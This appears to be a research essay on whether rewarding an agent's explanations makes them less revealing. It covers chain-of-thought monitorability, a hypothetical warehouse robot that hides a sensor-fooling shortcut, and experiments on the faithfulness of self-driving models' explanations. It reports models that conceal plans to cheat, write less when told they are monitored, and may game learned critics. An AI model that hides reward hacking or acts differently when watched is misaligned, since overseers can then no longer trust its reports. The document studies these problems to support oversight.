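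In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra also received about half as many of the more serious warnings about misaligned behaviour. That is encouraging, but a model that revealed less of its reasoning would also receive fewer warnings, to the extent that the warnings relied on that reasoning. The drop in reasoning after a mere mention of monitoring is harder to dismiss as obedience, because nobody in those tests had asked for less reasoning. Even so, a capable model may write little because it can do the task without writing more.

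A low controllability score isn't a guarantee either, as OpenAI acknowledged when it introduced the measure. Grading can train a model to stop disclosing something even if the model would fail every instruction about its reasoning. The robot that stops mentioning the sensor can't control its reports in this sense, so a controllability test would not detect the problem.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, sees a similar trend beyond this one measure. Its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The causes may have little to do with accidental grading. But OpenAI looked for damage from its accidental grading in models that came before Astra, and an amount of grading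 that had no clear effect on GPT-5.4 might have a larger effect on a model with much more control over what it writes.

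## Does the finding carry over to agents that do not think in words?

No published experiment appears to have graded the explanations of an agent that acts without language and then measured the effect on its behaviour. Applying the language-model results to an agent like the warehouse robot is therefore an inference. Part of it looks fairly safe, because the conditions that produce a concealed shortcut don't depend on language. They are a task reward that favours the shortcut, a grade that penalises admitting it, and an easy way to leave the admission out. But an explanation head differs from a chain of thought in ways that affect how easy the omission is and whether the grade affects behaviour at all.

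### How an explanation head differs from a chain of thought

A language model often needs its words to reach an answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied an eight-billion-parameter model that decides whether to intervene and gives one of five types of intervention as its reason. Before the model began to reason, its activations showed little connection with the reason it later stated, which suggests that it worked out the reason as it wrote. In most designs for the robot, by contrast, whatever made the gripper swing is already in the latent state when the head produces its first word, so the robot can report anything and still earn the point for delivery.

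Language models also start out fairly candid. They learn from text in which people explain themselves, which is probably why they often wrote down their plans to cheat until training discouraged it. The robot's explanation head starts from random weights, so its candour depends on the designers' examples. If those come from a hand-coded solver that always carries the parcel (Hu and Clune's demonstrations also came from a solver), no example describes the shortcut. After the gripper swings, the head will probably produce the closest sentence from its training examples, "I carried the parcel to bay 4 and set it down". In the simple model of the race between words and behaviour, the admission rate q would start near zero, and the grade would have almost no admissions to remove. Designers could write examples that describe the swing, but a program that could recognise the swing could also withhold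 the delivery point.

The head might still describe an unfamiliar event by combining familiar words. Das and colleagues tested this by leaving some combinations of colour and shape out of the answering network's training. It might learn about blue cars and green tables, for example, but not blue tables. The network named the shape in new combinations well above chance, though less accurately than in those it had trained on. A robot that had learned to report "the parcel is on the floor" and "the gripper is in the beam" on runs where it took no shortcut might therefore report both after taking one.

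A language model has also read a great deal about what people approve of, and the robot hasn't, but the robot can match its graders' beliefs without any model of people. An agent like DreamerV3 learns to predict its reward, so the robot's latent state almost certainly registers whether the light sensor recorded a delivery. It may not register where the parcel is. The head can learn to match graders who see only the sensor log by reading the sensor's record from the latent state, which may well be easier than finding the parcel. If so, the human simulator that worried Christiano and colleagues is the simpler of the two reporters.

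A small head probably can't adjust its report to the reader. GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less when testers mentioned that someone was monitoring its reasoning. The robot's head receives information about monitoring only if it appears in the camera image, so its reports in a test should resemble its reports in the warehouse.

The remaining difference favours the robot. Developers usually train such agents in simulators that record exactly where everything is, so a program can check many of the agent's statements. Das and colleagues used a program to generate their questions and answers from such records. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) similarly trains a language model to predict in words what its surroundings will be like after an action, and rewards it according to how well the prediction matches what follows. If a simulator graded the robot's reports,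 the robot would get credit for reporting the five parcels that fell behind the shelf.

However, a simulator records where the parcel is but not why the robot swung its gripper. Even facts can be hard to grade when events are partly random. In one test in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, the model has to predict a customer's next message, and a sensible prediction can differ from what the customer writes. Once the robot leaves the simulator for a real warehouse, there is also no simulator record to grade its answers against.

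### Where a grade's update lands

The three ways of attaching the words to the agent differ in what a grade can change and in what harm a false report does. The table covers the case where the designers apply the grade only to the words. If they add it to the total reward instead, the grade also changes the policy.

| Wiring | Where the grade's update lands | Cost of a false report |
|---|---|---|
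| The head reads the latent state, with the gradient blocked | On the head alone | None |
| The head and the policy share layers | On the head and the shared layers, so behaviour may shift as a side effect | None directly, though the update may damage layers that the policy needs |
| The policy reads the words before acting | On the network that writes the words, which changes the policy's input | High while the policy follows the words, and zero once it ignores or reinterprets them |

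The last row looks like the best protection, because a false sentence can spoil the action. Suppose the robot writes "carry the parcel to bay 4" before it acts, the grader likes the sentence, and the policy follows it in a share k of runs. In the other runs, the robot swings its gripper. Using the earlier rewards of 0.6 for proper work and 0.9 for the shortcut, the average task reward is

0.6k + 0.9(1 − k) = 0.9 − 0.3k.

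The sentence lowers the robot's task reward by 0.3k compared with taking the shortcut every time. If the policy always follows the words, k is 1, and a grader who favours that sentence gets the robot to do the task properly. But because the task reward falls as k rises, it trains the policy to stop following the sentence, and the loss disappears. Designers can prevent this by freezing the policy's weights after imitation, so that later training changes only the words.

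Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe the two extremes as a model producing its action through its words and producing it alongside them. They point out that one cannot tell which is happening from the fact that the words match the action.

### When the policy reinterprets the words

The closest experiment on this setup is in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021). It used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which each player builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's town centre. One network, the instructor, looks at the game and picks one of 500 common instructions that people had written, such as "attack with dragon". A second network, the executor, reads the instruction and the game state and moves the units. Both were first trained to imitate people, using 76,045 pairs of instructions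 and actions from 5,392 games. The researchers then trained both together with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing or drawing, without grading the instructions themselves.

The share of games won rose from 30.3% to 65.7%, but the meanings of some words shifted. The executor sometimes built a different unit from the one the instruction named, and "swordman" changed meaning more than other words. Jacob and colleagues suggest this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger in the game, so a player who misreads "swordman" as "spearman" wins more often. For a similar reason, training could lead the robot's policy to swing the gripper when the instruction is "carry the parcel".

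The researchers measured the shift by pairing the trained executor with the original instructor, which still used words as people do. The pair won 48.4% of games. The drop from 65.7% is weak evidence by itself, because the original instructor was also less skilled at winning.

A second executor gives a better comparison. It trained on three versions of the game with different unit strengths, each with its own instructor. It won 76.5% of games with its own instructor and 60.7% with the original one, a drop almost as large. The clearest evidence for a shift in meaning is a count of how often each executor built the wrong unit. Jacob and colleagues added up these error rates over all the unit types and got 2.98 for the executor trained on one version of the game and 1.98 for the one trained on three.

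They also proved a result for a much simpler game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. Let a be the chance that the instructor picks the conventional phrase and b the chance that the executor obeys it. If the two shapes are equally common and only the right button earns a point, the average reward is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

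This equals 1 when both always follow the convention or both always reverse it. Training reverses the meanings whenever a + b starts below 1. For example, if the instructor starts out picking the right phrase 30% of the time and the executor starts out obeying 60% of the time, the executor will learn to do the opposite of what it hears.

The proof for several tasks adds a second instructor, whose correct buttons are swapped. If both instructors start out the same, their early errors push the executor in opposite directions and cancel, so an executor that starts out obeying more than half the time keeps the conventional meaning. The proofs cover only agents with one adjustable number each, but they suggest that designers can protect the meaning of words by giving one policy many different uses for them. In the warehouse, that could mean training the robot on jobs where "carry the parcel" earns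 reward only if the robot carries it.

### When explanations and actions share a memory

Lampinen and colleagues provide the best evidence that training an explanation head can change what an agent does. Their agents started with no knowledge of language and earned a point for finding the odd one out among four objects. One object might be the only green one, while every other feature appeared on two objects, so the agent had to consider all four. During training, a program described an object when the agent was close to it ("This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner") and explained the agent's choice after it was made ("Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped"). The head learned to predict these sentences, and the researchers tested the agents without supplying any.

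In the hardest version, the agent also had to experiment. In each episode, a hidden rule made only one feature count, which could be colour, shape or texture. In each of the first three trials, the agent could use a magic wand to change one feature of one object, then choose the resulting odd one out and see whether it earned a point. A fourth trial, worth ten points, tested whether the agent had found the rule.

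| Task | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, flat grid | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Experiments, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Experiments, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Guessing among four objects would give 25%, so without explanations the agents learned almost nothing on three of the four tasks. The sentences had to be relevant to help. On the basic task, agents learned much more slowly from sentences that described the room but ignored what the agent was doing. In the experiments, only sentences about the agent's own behaviour worked. Sentences drawn at random from all possible rooms never helped.

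To predict a sentence that varies with the situation, a shared memory has to hold the facts in that sentence, and the policy can then use them. A bland report that suits every run requires hardly any facts. Rewarding the robot for "Delivery registered at bay 4" would not train its memory to keep track of the parcel, so the grade would probably not bring the improvement in behaviour that Lampinen and colleagues saw.

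They also found, more encouragingly, that agents came to choose by whichever feature they had learned to mention. Agents that had learned to mention texture, for example, chose by texture in 86.2% of tests, compared with 15.4% for agents without explanations. An agent that consistently mentioned texture would usually have been giving its real reason, but its explanation would have been wrong for about one choice in seven.

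But every feature earned the same reward in training, so the explanations only had to break a tie. In the other tasks, the explanations and the reward favoured the same choice. None of these experiments set the explanations against the reward, as the warehouse does when the shortcut earns 0.3 more than proper work. We don't know whether a shared memory could pull behaviour towards an honest report against that advantage.

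### What people's ratings can show

Peng and colleagues built an agent that plays text adventure games and keeps a graph of facts about the game, such as where it is and what it is carrying. When choosing an action, its policy gives each fact a weight, called attention. A program then uses fixed templates to turn the facts with the most attention into sentences such as "I have the lamp". The agent trained on the game score, sometimes with a bonus for discovering new facts, and nobody graded the explanations. On average it earned about 28% of the available points across nine games, against 31% for the best comparison agent, so this way of explaining reduced performance only slightly.

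The agent reads and writes text to play, so it is an imperfect example of an agent without language. Its design is still relevant because it has no separate head that could learn to produce explanations that graders prefer. Training on grades of its explanations could change them only by changing the attention or the facts in the graph, and the policy uses both. This makes false explanations harder to produce but still possible, because attention can sometimes move from one fact to another without changing the action.

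Forty people compared these explanations with ones made from the words in the game's text that received the most attention. For each pair, they chose which explanation gave them more confidence in the agent's choice, which sounded more like human thinking and which better helped them understand the choice. They preferred the graph-based explanations on all three questions. Their answers to the three questions were strongly correlated (0.67 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the questions may largely have measured one overall impression.

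The agent also produced longer explanations of whole games. A program searched hundreds of recorded games for steps that usually occur together, such as taking an egg and later opening it. A language model trained on transcripts of human players then removed steps that a person would have been unlikely to take. Raters found the explanations clearer and more convincing with this filter than without it. The filter raised the ratings by making the account more like one a person would give, and it used no information about how the agent chose its actions.

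Ratings like these can show which explanation readers prefer and whether they feel able to follow the agent's goals, but not whether the lamp affected the agent's choice. An engineer could test that by deleting "I have the lamp" from the graph and checking whether the agent still goes into the dark room. If developers used the ratings as a reward, they would be training the explainer to make readers feel that they understand the agent, and an explainer that wasn't limited to fixed sentences could learn to do this without becoming more accurate.

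### Is the pressure stronger or weaker without language?

If the robot explains itself through a read-only head, its words don't affect its actions. The lying cost c is then zero unless the designers add one, and the payoff threshold depends entirely on checks. One could argue from this that grading is more dangerous for such an agent. However, a grade that trains only the read-only head can't make the behaviour worse. The harm is that the supervisor loses information, and a robot that never learned to admit the shortcut was providing little of it.

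Language models are also more like agents that don't think in words than they seem. On Yan and Hewitt's length and judging tasks, language models didn't need to plan their hacks in writing either. When any agent can do a task without words, the task doesn't constrain what the agent says, so its explanations can be a problem whether or not it normally thinks in words.

A head with a few hundred units can easily learn a stock sentence, which is enough to score well, though it may be too small to invent a convincing story. Das and colleagues trained one answering network on an agent that received blank images, so the network could only learn which answers were common. On one kind of question about whether two sets of objects were equally numerous, it was right 70% of the time, against 73% for the network attached to their best predictive agent. If most of the robot's deliveries look normal to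 the grader, a head that always reports a normal delivery will also score well.

The more serious objection is that every explanation head described above learned by imitating supplied answers or sentences, not from reward. If the example for a run says "I dropped the parcel", a bland report scores badly on that run, so this training does not favor agreeable reports. The success of Lampinen and colleagues' agents is therefore weak evidence either way about the effects of grading. Imitation still copies any mistakes in the examples, so a head that learned from people who saw only the sensor log would repeat whatever those people believed.

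Developers may also add human judgement after imitation, as DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team did with simulated agents in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The agents first copied people. Other people then marked moments when an agent moved towards its goal or away from it. A network learned to predict these marks, and its predictions became part of the training reward. The agents improved on all of the team's measures. The marks concerned progress on the task, but a team could easily collect the same kind for explanations.

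Another result suggests that the words might change quickly if that happened. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to predict most of the explanations well before they mastered the tasks. Concealment is more likely when the words change faster than the behaviour. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents' explanation head learned from complete, correct sentences, and a grade on a finished report would give it much less to learn from.

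### The missing experiment

Newer world models with language outputs have not filled the gap, because they tend to be language models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) predicts in text what an agent will observe next in seven kinds of setting, including web pages, phone screens and command-line terminals. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model predicts in sentences the result and reward of each possible move in a game, and the agent is designed to choose its move by comparing these predictions. But both systems learned their habits of expression from human text, and a prediction of what comes next doesn't explain why the agent acted.

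Other researchers have graded explanations outside language models, but without an agent whose behaviour could change. *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016) trained a network to explain why an image belongs to a category, using reinforcement learning to reward sentences that distinguished that category from others. The network received the predicted category as an input, so the classifier had already made its decision. A sentence can earn this reward by naming features typical of the category, even if they do not appear in the image. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) added a separately trained model that looks for each phrase in the image and scores how well it matches.

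Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Translate Policy to Language*, where they reward explanations of what agents do. The rewards are based on language models' judgements of the explanations, and the resulting explanations helped readers predict the agents' decisions better than those from rival methods. But a separate language model writes the explanations, so the experiment doesn't test how grading affects an agent that explains itself.

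*Why2Speak* shows why such an experiment has to measure more than the words. Reinforcement learning for accuracy raised the agreement between the model's stated reasons and the correct labels from 0.378 to 0.425, and adding faithfulness to the objective raised it to 0.474. According to the paper, this is not evidence of more faithful reasoning, because a model can learn to name the right category without having acted for that reason.

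Researchers could test this directly without a frontier model. They could build the warehouse as a small grid world, give the robot a sensor that it can fool, and train an explanation head on examples that include honest descriptions of the shortcut. They could then grade the reports using only the words and the sensor log, keep an ungraded copy for comparison, and count the real shortcuts in the simulator. Repeating this for the three wirings and for several starting rates of admission would test the main predictions. With a blocked gradient, admissions should disappear and the shortcut rate should match that of the ungraded copy. If the policy takes the words as input, shortcuts may become rarer at first and then return as the policy stops following the words. The shared design is the hardest to predict, because the only comparable results come from tasks in which honest explanations and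 reward never conflicted.

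## What do driving models show when their explanations are rewarded?

Work on some self-driving models comes close to the missing experiment. Developers have rewarded these models, called vision-language-action models, for their written explanations as well as their driving. Such a model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, plans a path for the next few seconds, and writes a reason for it, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". Anyone can compare the reason with the path without interpreting a latent state.

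In these driving models, a pretrained language model that also processes images writes the explanation, which limits what these cases show about an agent like the warehouse robot. The language model has already learned human habits of explanation, which the robot's explanation head lacks when its training starts. The model in *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a little closer to a world-model agent. It plans half a second of driving, generates an image of what the road should look like by then, reasons about that image and revises its plan. But it too learned from large collections of images and written instructions before it learned to drive.

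The path is a better match for the robot's actions. In the most closely studied models, a separate network draws the path and has access to the images as well as the words, so it can drive without relying on the explanation.

### Three rewards for one drive

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the best-documented case. The model first learned by imitation from 700,000 video segments of human driving, each with a reference explanation. Labellers looked for possible causes in the two seconds before a decision and used the six seconds after it to see what the driver did. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, and people wrote or checked roughly a tenth. A reference explanation is therefore an observer's account of why a human driver acted, not a record of what causes the model's own path.

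Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward in three parts:

- *Explanation quality.* A reasoning model compares the explanation with the reference, looking at the latest camera image, and gives a grade from 0 to 5. An explanation with the right behaviour and the right causes earns 5, one with roughly the right behaviour but incomplete reasoning earns 3, and one that is unrelated or opposite earns 0.
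- *Agreement.* A program converts the path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and searches the explanation for the intended manoeuvre. The model earns 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. An explanation that the program can't interpret also earns 0.
- *Path quality.* The model loses reward for straying from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky movement.

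The grader scores explanations without access to the model's path, so this grade alone does not reward the model for driving differently. The agreement reward depends on both the explanation and the path.

NVIDIA's team added the rewards one at a time to a small, half-billion-parameter version of the model. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path, and a close encounter is a near miss or collision with another road user.

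| Training | Explanation grade | Agreement | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Explanation grade | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Explanation grade and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Both, plus a safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The study in the second row comes closest in this literature to a direct test of grading explanations. The explanations improved by 45% according to the grader, but they agreed less with the driving. The model had learned to write what someone watching a good driver would write, but the car did not drive that way. The algebra predicts this when the grade doesn't depend on the behaviour, although these explanations hid nothing that the reward favoured.

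The drop in agreement from 0.62 to 0.53 calls for some caution because *Alpamayo-R1* gives one figure per condition, without the spread between training runs. If the agreement score treats uninterpretable explanations as the reward does, part of the drop could also come from richer explanations that the program failed to parse. The rise in the grade has a different weakness, because the same model graded the explanations in both training and evaluation.

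A model can earn the agreement reward by changing its explanation to fit its path or its path to fit its explanation. Here, training seems to have changed the paths. The explanations still matched the references as well as before, and path error fell even though neither reward compared the path with the human's. In one example, the imitation-trained model wrote that it would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but it stopped partway and never started again. After training with the agreement reward, the car completed the sequence.

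For the warehouse, this suggests giving the grader a record of the gripper's movements. A robot would then lose the point if it reported setting the parcel down when its gripper had swung through the beam. But NVIDIA's program checks only what the car does, so "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the red light" both match a car that slows.

Learning to explain also seems to have improved driving before any reinforcement learning, as it helped Lampinen and colleagues' agents. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, a model that had learned to write explanations left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for one that had learned only to plan paths.

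### From the camera image to the path

Foutter and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning affected the reasoning of the Alpamayo models. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator read the explanations from before and after training and judged whether they differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version planned a path closer to the human driver's.

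The sideways error fell most reliably when the explanation had also improved. But it also fell in scenes where neither explanation fitted, and in scenes where the annotator preferred the earlier one. When the earlier and later explanations were similar, the gains in speeding up and slowing down were about the same whether or not the explanations fitted the scene. The two hundred scenes were split into so many groups that some were small, and the researchers call the link inconclusive. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that driving improved mainly through better reasoning.

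They then set out what a faithful explanation would require. The observation o leads to a description of the scene z₁, which leads to a justification z₂, a named manoeuvre z₃ and finally the path a. In the strictest case, each stage depends only on the one before it:

p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃).

If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the network that draws its path must not be able to use the camera images to keep it in its lane. No practical car could fully meet this condition, because a phrase like "turn right" doesn't contain the position of the kerb, so the network has to use the images again.

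Testing the condition means editing the explanation and watching the path, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical to optimise directly. Their substitute is a set of checks on whether one stage makes sense given another. R(u, v) is 1 if v is consistent with u and 0 if it isn't, and the consistency of the whole trace is the product

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a).

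If any check fails, the product is zero. The last check compares the path directly with the justification. For example, if the justification is a fallen tree across the lane and the manoeuvre is "slow down", a path that slows slightly and keeps going matches the manoeuvre but not the justification.

A faithful policy provably always has F = 1 if the checks are perfect, because each stage comes from the one before it. But F = 1 does not show that a policy is faithful, because a planner that computes its path directly from the images and separately writes a consistent explanation would also pass every check.

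Even the first half of the proof depends on a strong assumption, that whatever a stage leads to also makes sense given that stage. A car that writes "pedestrian ahead, so accelerate", and accelerates because it wrote that, fails the check even though it has given its real reason. A car that brakes because it has described a speed bump that isn't there also fails. The score rewards sound reasoning as well as honest reporting. A developer probably wants both from a car, but a supervisor looking for faults needs the car to report its bad reasons too.

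### Training on the checks

To turn the checks into a reward, Foutter and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter critic, Pinocchio, on consistency labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The planner's reward combined path accuracy with the logarithm of the critic's estimated probability that each pair was consistent. A probability of 0.9 lowers the reward by about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 lowers it by 2.3, so one pair rated very likely inconsistent lowers the reward more than many pairs rated slightly uncertain.

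The planner trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Gemini judging consistency. All versions below the first row started from the same imitation-trained model.

| What the extra training rewarded | Consistent overall | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 |
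| Explanations that match an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Explanations that predict the final answer | 25.0% | 5.55 |
| Explanations that pass a swap test | 43.9% | 4.20 |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences. The last row is 4 points above the row for expert explanations and 18 points above the row for accurate paths. The expert-matching reward, which resembles NVIDIA's explanation grade, did better than Pinocchio at keeping the scene description true to the image (76.9% against 69.2%), but worse at making the path fit the justification (64.8% against 71.1%).

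Rewarding only the path raised consistency by almost 16 points, even though the explanations weren't graded. As in Xiong and colleagues' results with language models, training on outputs made the reasoning look better. Adding the swap test, which substituted explanations to see whether their content mattered, raised consistency almost no further. It may still have made the planner depend more on its explanations, but the consistency score doesn't measure that.

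The researchers also tested the planner on rare dangers by using an image model to add hazards such as a fire, a wrong-way car or a falling cyclist to 66 German scenes. The Pinocchio-trained planner recognised the hazard and planned a matching response in 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's successor to Alpamayo-R1. This reported 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes against three.

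The Pinocchio-trained planner's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, but its explanation did so in only 18.2%. So in at least nine of the 66 scenes, the path responded to a hazard that the explanation had not taken into account. The hazard must have affected the path independently of the explanation, even after training meant to prevent this.

### Could a planner learn to please the critic?

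Pinocchio is a learned grader, so a planner could in principle score higher without giving better explanations. This would have been hard to detect in the experiment, because Gemini both supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and judged the results. A phrasing that Gemini wrongly rates highly could earn reward in training and then count as an improvement in the evaluation.

Four people labelled 100 traces to check Gemini's judgement, and Gemini agreed with their majority on 87% to 95%, depending on the pair of stages. But those traces came from the critic's dataset, which contained expert explanations, outputs of the imitation-trained planner and deliberately damaged versions, and none from a planner trained for thousands of updates on the critic's reward. On held-out examples from the same dataset, Pinocchio had a balanced accuracy of 87%. Random mistakes by the critic would do little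 harm, but training would favour any wording that it regularly approves by mistake.

There is no direct sign that the planner gamed its reward. Its gain over its rival was smallest on the two checks that involve the scene description, where the critic was least accurate. This looks more like learning from a noisy reward than gaming it.

A bland explanation seems the more likely way to satisfy the critic. "The road ahead is clear, so keep lane" passes all five checks on most stretches of road, and the score doesn't account for what an explanation leaves out. If a car slows partly because of a parked van and partly because of a shadow, it can leave out the shadow without lowering its score. A planner might also choose paths that are easy to describe. This could account for some of the rise in path error from 4.17 to 4.32, though an ordinary trade-off between two rewards would also explain it.

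A fair test would have new annotators read the explanations after training and record how much each one discloses and whether it is consistent. A second critic trained on other people's labels would also help, because the planner would never have trained against it. Dingeto's replacement reader helped for the same reason.

### Editing the words and the scene

Editing a model's explanation can show whether its planned path depends on the words, which consistency scores can't show. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, replaced a model's explanation in a driving simulator and kept everything else the same. The explanations of one model, ORION, agreed with its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The researchers then took one of ORION's own explanations that made it brake and inserted it throughout a drive. This shortened the distance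 ORION planned to travel over three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

So changing the text changes ORION's path, but not to match what the new text says. An engineer who replaces "bay 4" with "bay 7" in the robot's report therefore has to check whether the robot drives to bay 7. If it just does something different, the explanation isn't guiding its actions in any useful sense.

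Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, build this distinction into their measure. They edit an explanation in several ways, record how far the path moves, and subtract how far it moves when they paraphrase the explanation without changing its meaning. The table gives the result as a share of how far the path moves when they black out the cameras.

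| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

Only Alpamayo 1.5 responds clearly to all three changes of meaning. AutoVLA responds most to whether there is any text. ORION's figures come from a different set of recorded drives.

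Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak, since even the edits that changed the meaning moved the path at most about a fifth as far as blacking out the cameras did. That standard seems harsh, because a car without cameras has almost no information about the road, and a sensible driver shouldn't hit a parked truck because of a false sentence. The comparison helps show the size of the effect, but nobody knows how large it should be for a faithful explanation.

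The difference between the two Alpamayo models may show what rewarding agreement does. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released version of Alpamayo-R1 had only imitation training, while version 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues also found that edits moved the older model's path three to five times less than the newer one's, and they attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. But they note that version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. If the reward is the cause, it made the model's path depend more on its sentences, whereas the concern about the robot was that its policy would learn to ignore them.

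An explanation can have more influence on the planned path without describing it more accurately. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model had stated that it would go left or right and checked which side its planned path ended on. Alpamayo 1.5 ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, about what a coin toss would give, Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, and AutoVLA in 187 of 202. AutoVLA's words describe its path well even though they have little influence on it, while the other two models' words have more influence but describe the path badly. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing ORION and Alpamayo 1.5.

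AutoVLA's accuracy is easy to explain if its words and path both follow from the same images, since they could then agree without either influencing the other. Alpamayo 1.5's result is harder to explain, because NVIDIA's agreement reward covers steering. The test may be partly responsible. Alpamayo's explanations often mention a slight "nudge" around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left within its lane can still end up to the right if the road bends that way. Another possible cause is that NVIDIA's reinforcement learning works with a path made of text-like tokens, whereas on the road the separate network produces the path, so agreement learned with the tokens may not fully carry over.

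Explanations fare better in tests that edit the scene. Manalu and colleagues erased the object an explanation had cited, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer cited the missing object, but the paths did not always change with the explanations. In one case the explanation changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet the path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

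Good answers about a scene may not predict good driving across models either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu and Rao, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about causes in traffic and found no significant correlation between how well they answered and how accurate their paths were. A test of only 13 models could easily miss a moderate correlation.

### How far should the words steer the car?

When the path depends on the explanation, a wrong explanation can make the car hit something. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting text that said the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was as obvious as a stopped car filling the lane.

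The simulator's images differ from those in Alpamayo's training, which probably weakened its vision and exaggerated the effect of its text on its driving. The model also got stuck on one empty road while writing about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. It completed the route once the researchers replaced its text. Its explanations were false about the road but quite possibly faithful about why it had stopped, a combination that lowers a consistency score.

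Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, treat the influence of the words as something to adjust. Alpamayo 1.5 draws its path in a series of small steps. At each step, their method computes the next movement with the explanation, v₁, and without it, v₀, and then uses

v = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀).

Setting the explanation's weight w to 0 removes its influence, 1 leaves the model unchanged, and 2 doubles the influence. A controller was also trained to choose w at every step. This involved trying each weight on 120 training scenes, finishing the plan and measuring how close it came to the human driver's path. Small networks then learned to predict which weight would do best. Each version then drove through 300 simulated scenes.

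| Weight on the explanation | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 (unchanged model) | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

Each version drove each scene once, so a gap of ten scenes could be partly due to chance. The controller also did best on recorded scenes from Waymo's driving benchmark, where people had rated possible paths. It scored 8.30, compared with 8.24 for the unchanged model and 7.97 with the influence doubled.

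The car drove passably without its explanation, failing only nine more scenes than the unchanged model, though it had noticeably more collisions. The researchers also compared the model's plans with the human's path without letting the car drive. In that test, deleting the explanation brought the plans 3% closer to the human's path, and halving its influence brought them 10% closer. A developer who optimised only for that match would reduce the explanation's influence.

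The robot's task reward had a similar effect in the simple model, where it taught the policy to stop following an instruction to carry the parcel. That instruction lowered the robot's reward because it was honest, whereas the driving explanations lower accuracy because they are sometimes wrong, or lead to an overconfident plan even when they read correctly. The reader is worse off in both cases, since the sentence on the screen looks the same whether the weight w is 0 or 2. A developer using such a controller could at least record the weight next to each sentence.

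### Obfuscation or loose coupling?

Obfuscation is a learned change that makes explanations less revealing while the behaviour continues. Most of these results don't meet that definition. Nobody has shown that ORION's or AutoVLA's explanations once influenced the driving and stopped doing so under training. Apparently, their explanations and paths were only loosely coupled from the start. The same is true of the scenes where reinforcement learning improved Alpamayo's path but left its explanation as poor as before. Lowering w weakens the coupling further but doesn't change the text.

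The fall in agreement from 0.62 to 0.53 is a better candidate. It appeared during training, the explanation grade was the only new reward, and a reader would afterwards have been wrong more often about what the car was going to do. If the figure holds up over repeated runs, the effect on the reader was mild obfuscation. It differed from the concealment that language models learned when graders penalised their plans to cheat, because the driving run had no reward for driving that could conflict with the explanation grade.

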